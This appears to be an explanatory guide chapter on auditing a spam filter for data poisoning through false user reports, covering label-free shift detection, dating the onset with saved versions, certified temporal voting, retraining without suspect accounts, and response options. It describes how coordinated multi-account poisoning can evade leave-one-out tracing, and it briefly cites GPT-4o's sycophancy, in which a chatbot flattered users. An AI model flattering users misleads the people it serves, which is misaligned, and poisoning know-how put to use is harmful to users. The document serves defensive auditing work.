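Staff can label an email in seconds, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method for detecting harmful changes in the inputs before the correct answers are known.

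D3M requires a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input, instead of a single set. Sampling from this range gives alternative labels, which tend to differ more from the model's usual labels on unfamiliar inputs. For a batch of m inputs, the disagreement rate of the k-th set of sampled labels is

d(k) = (1/m) × Σ [sampled label ≠ usual label].

D3M records the largest d(k) in the batch. Before deployment, the operator repeats this on many batches of held-out data to find the normal range of this maximum. In live use, D3M raises an alarm if a batch's maximum falls in the top 5% or 10% of the held-out maximums.

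With 50 inputs per batch and a false-alarm rate below 10%, D3M flagged 99% of harmful batches of tissue images from a different hospital, 74% of batches from a newly collected set of everyday photographs and 69% of batches of heart-disease records from other hospitals. With ten inputs per batch, it flagged 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs. In another test, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed almost as well on later records, and D3M raised few alarms.

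Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of D3M works for models with two labels, under three main assumptions:

- The rule that connects inputs to correct answers has not changed.
- The live inputs differ from the original ones by no more than a fixed amount, and disagreement rises by enough to exceed what that difference could explain.
- The model was accurate on its original data. With a poorly trained model, the detection rate can be about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

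The first assumption fails in cases such as the lapsed web address that a spammer bought. D3M also monitors one fixed model, so it doesn't test whether poison entered between two versions. In a poisoning audit, it may be most useful for monitoring the reference model. If D3M raises an alarm for the March filter, today's mail may include kinds of messages that the filter wasn't trained to classify, and its label in a flip deserves less weight.

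*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer, related monitor on models for tabular data. On two of seven datasets with harmless changes, the monitor still raised false alarms on more than 90% of batches. The researchers exclude changed answers, adversarial inputs and engineering errors from its scope.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that D3M and similar methods include no procedure for responding to an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) suggests that the operator may stop using the model and start retraining. Immediate retraining is risky if the cause might be poison, because the false reports would still be in the data.

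### Dating the onset with saved versions

Suppose nobody notices the watch adverts until September, and the provider has kept every monthly version of the filter. The auditor can run the disputed adverts through each version and see when the output changes. The table shows what a sudden attack and a slow one might look like.

| Version | Sudden attack: adverts let through | Slow attack: adverts let through | Slow attack: average spam score |
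|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2% | 2% | 0.96 |
| April | 2% | 2% | 0.91 |
| May | 3% | 3% | 0.83 |
| June | 2% | 6% | 0.71 |
| July | 97% | 58% | 0.48 |
| August | 98% | 91% | 0.27 |
| September | 98% | 98% | 0.11 |

In the sudden attack, the data that changed the answer arrived between the June and July training cut-offs, so the auditor can concentrate on reports from those weeks about watches. When there are many versions, the auditor can use a binary search, testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. With 64 versions, this takes about six tests.

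This search dates a slow attack too late. The labels again change mostly in July, but only because many scores crossed the 0.5 threshold then. The average score had been falling since April, so the first false reports probably arrived before the April cut-off. The date of a changed label shows that poison had entered by then, but is little guide to how much earlier it began.

Scores also change for harmless reasons. The auditor can compare the watch adverts with similar spam that nobody falsely reported, such as adverts for counterfeit handbags. If the handbag scores stay near 0.96 while the watch scores fall, general retraining is unlikely to explain the drop. If the handbag scores vary by 0.05 from month to month, the small fall in April could be chance, but the provider should still treat the April version as suspect.

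Binary search also fails if the answer changes more than once. A version from before watch adverts became common might let them through because it had never learned to recognise them. A later version would block them, and the poisoned one would let them through again. Running every version takes more work but shows every change.

### What a vote among dated models can prove

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, define attacks by their dates. An attacker who can open more accounts can cheaply add more poisoned examples, but can't go back and add them to last year's data. If poisoned examples change the data between t(first) and t(last), and data collection ends at t(end), then

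earliness = t(end) − t(first) + 1

duration = t(last) − t(first) + 1.

For example, if collection ends in September and the poison arrived in June and July, the earliness is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 months and the duration is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 months.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each month on the last n months of data. The k newest models then vote on each input, and ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

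Suppose the vote's answer is y. To test it against attacks with an earliness of at most τ months, set aside the newest τ models and let V(y) be the number of votes for y among the rest. The theorem states that no such attack can change the answer if, for every other label z,

V(y) ≥ V(z) + min(τ, k) + T(z),

where T(z) is 1 if z would win a tie against y, and 0 otherwise.

Poison that arrived in the last τ months can't affect a model whose training data ended before then, so the older models vote as they did before. At worst, the attacker makes all the newer models vote for z. There are at most min(τ, k) of them, so y still has at least V(y) votes and z has at most V(z) + min(τ, k). If the condition holds, y either has more votes than z or has the same number and wins the tie.

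Take nine monthly models that all label a message spam. An attack that began within the last four months can affect only the newest four, which leaves five votes for spam. The condition holds even if ties go to "legitimate":

5 ≥ 0 + 4 + 1.

An attack that began five months ago could change five of the nine votes. Only four votes for spam would be certain, fewer than the five that could change, so the guarantee fails.

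Wang and Feizi note that the result also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If the nine models agree today, an attack from the last four months has not changed the vote. The vote could still be wrong because of an older attack or an ordinary mistake that all nine share.

The proof assumes only that each model's data ends in its own month, so it also covers the provider's ordinary saved versions. Protection against attacks of limited duration also requires limiting how far back each model's data goes. A four-month attack can affect at most four models, whenever it took place, if each model learns from one month alone, but a single poisoned month can affect every later version if each learns from all earlier data.

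The theorem assumes that the attacker can't directly set the timestamps, though they can still choose when to submit a report, or suppress an honest item and resubmit it later. The provider's server arrival times meet this assumption unless someone can edit the database.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories. The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, chose the right category for 54.09% of later headlines. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the vote on a sizable share of headlines was provably safe from attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier. Wang and Feizi call the accuracy lost by voting "minimal" but report it only in graphs.

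Accuracy may fall sharply on fast-changing subjects even when it falls only slightly on average. When the researchers trained a single model on the latest 12 months instead of one month, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%.

The vote also delays legitimate learning as much as it delays poisoning. If nine filters vote and only those trained since June recognise QR-code adverts, those filters will not have a majority until October, when there are five of them. A vote among old models is therefore better suited to checking a disputed answer than to filtering live mail.

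### Retraining without the suspect data

Saved versions show when the answer changed. To test whether particular reports caused the change, the provider can train the filter again without them. Random choices in training can also change labels, so one retraining is not enough. A good test has three sets of models, trained by the same recipe with five random seeds each:

- The first set learns from all the data.
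- The second set learns from everything except the suspect reports.
- The third set leaves out the same number of other reports, chosen at random.

Suppose the models in the first set let through 95% to 99% of the watch adverts, those in the second 2% to 6%, and those in the third 94% to 98%. If removing the suspect reports made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the second set had the five lowest rates among the ten models in the first two sets. The high rates in the third set show that training on less data is not the explanation.

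The retraining must start from scratch or from a version that predates the suspect reports. If the provider continues training the current filter, the effect of those reports may persist even after they are removed from the data. For a large model, starting from a saved version takes much less compute than starting from scratch, which is another reason to date the onset first.

The test can fail if the attacker uses several accounts. Suppose three accounts submit the same poisoned examples and the auditor removes one account at a time. After each removal, the other two still teach the filter the same behaviour, so every account looks innocent. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, proved this for an idealised case. For a model θ, let L_c(θ) be its average error on clean data and L_p(θ) its average error on poisoned data. If a share α of the training data is clean, training minimises

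α × L_c(θ) + (1 − α) × L_p(θ).

If one model can minimise both errors at once, then for any α between 0 and 1, every model that minimises the sum also minimises both errors. Removing one of several identical poisoned accounts therefore changes α but not the set of best models. A backdoor can allow one model to minimise both errors because clean messages don't contain the trigger. With the watch adverts, honest users may report the same messages as spam, so the clean and poisoned data conflict and removing one account could have a partial effect.

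The remedy is to remove suspect accounts together, such as all those opened in the same week or from the same network. Rose and colleagues choose the accounts by starting from one misclassified input. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and their method scores each contributor by how closely the pushes from that contributor's most relevant examples align with the direction of the wrong answer. They tested it against ten attacks on image, text and malware data.

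Other tracing methods look for individual poisoned examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two of these methods performed less well on unbalanced training data, and a collection of user reports may be unbalanced. A high score is a reason to include an account in the retraining test, but it is not enough to accuse anyone. Rose and colleagues warn that an accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent contributor.

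The retraining test can show that the reports caused the behaviour, but it can't show intent. The people who sent the reports may have liked watch adverts or pressed the wrong button. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company's developers produced an unwanted change while trying to improve a chatbot's personality, because they gave too much weight to short-term user feedback. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as accounts that one person opened in bulk, identical reports sent seconds apart, or payments from the seller.

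### Choosing a response

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the fastest response. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

The same step would have a serious drawback for the mail provider. If the sample is representative, 4,400 of the 5,000 messages that the April filter newly delivers each day are legitimate. Returning to the March filter would block the 600 spam messages, including the 200 watch adverts, but would also send the 4,400 legitimate messages to the spam folder. That is worthwhile only if delivering one of those spam messages does more than seven times as much harm, on average, as hiding a legitimate one. The provider could avoid most of the harm to legitimate mail with a narrower rollback, using the March filter for watch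 adverts and the April filter for everything else.

Blocking the accounts that sent the false reports stops them from adding more poison, but the filter keeps what it has already learned. The seller can also open new accounts. A block that only excludes an account's reports from training is easy to reverse, so the provider can impose one on weaker evidence than it would need to close the account.

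Retraining without the suspect reports removes the cause and preserves most of what the model learned from honest reports. It takes longer than the narrow rollback, which the provider can use in the meantime, and it works only if the auditor has found enough of the poisoned reports.

Retraining towards the old model's answers, as Visa's patent application suggests, is much riskier. In the sample, the March filter is wrong on 88% of the flips to legitimate. A filter retrained on the March filter's labels would block the watch adverts again, but it would also send the new shop's newsletters back to the spam folder. The provider should use the old labels only for messages that staff have checked.

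Pawlak and colleagues tested parts of an automatic system for models that learn from successive batches of data without access to earlier ones. This way of training made poisoning more damaging. When the researchers blurred one of the two classes in a single batch, final accuracy fell from 60.5% to 46.0%, with large losses on both earlier and later batches. When the model could store 2,000 examples, the damage stayed almost entirely within the poisoned batch. A provider that updates last month's filter on new reports alone may therefore be more vulnerable to poisoning than one that retrains on all its data.

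In their design, the system saves the weights before each batch, trains on the batch and then tests for poison. If the test raises an alarm, the system restores the saved weights and skips the batch. The test measures how far the model's average activations moved in each layer. It raises an alarm if the distance builds up across the layers more steeply than it did in any of several training runs on an early batch, which the operator assumes is clean.

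With this threshold, the test caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class in a batch and 60% of attacks that blurred half of them. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean batches. If one update in 100 is poisoned, roughly three-quarters of the automatic rollbacks would discard a clean update.

Accuracy on held-out examples from the same batch was not a reliable alternative, because those examples contained the poison too. The poisoned models scored reasonably well on them and much worse on clean images. The mail provider could use a similar system to pause an update, but a person should review the flips before discarding a month of reports that may be honest.

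### Wording the findings

In the report, the auditor should claim only what the evidence supports. The auditor should also state the grade of the evidence that the reference is clean, because a finding about poisoning may depend on that evidence.

| Evidence | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| No alarm in a 30-day paired run | "The two versions differed no more than clean updates do, overall and in the 100 groups tested. The audit cannot exclude a backdoor whose trigger did not appear or appeared too rarely to stand out." |
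| An alarm that pipeline checks do not explain | "The current filter disagrees with the reference about watch adverts far more often than clean updates would explain. The cause is unknown." |
| Correct labels for a random sample | "The current filter was right about 440 of 500 sampled flips to legitimate, but wrong about all 20 watch adverts. Poisoning is one possible cause." |
| Tests on saved versions | "The filter began to let most of these adverts through in the July version. Scores had been falling since April, so the data responsible may have started to arrive before the April cut-off." |
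| Repeated retraining | "Without 1,200 reports from 40 accounts, all five retrained filters blocked nearly all the adverts. Removing other reports had no such effect. The 1,200 reports caused the fault, but this test does not show why the account holders sent them." |
| Repeated retraining and account records | "The 1,200 reports caused the fault. One person opened all 40 accounts within an hour and received payments from the watch seller. The evidence strongly supports deliberate poisoning." |
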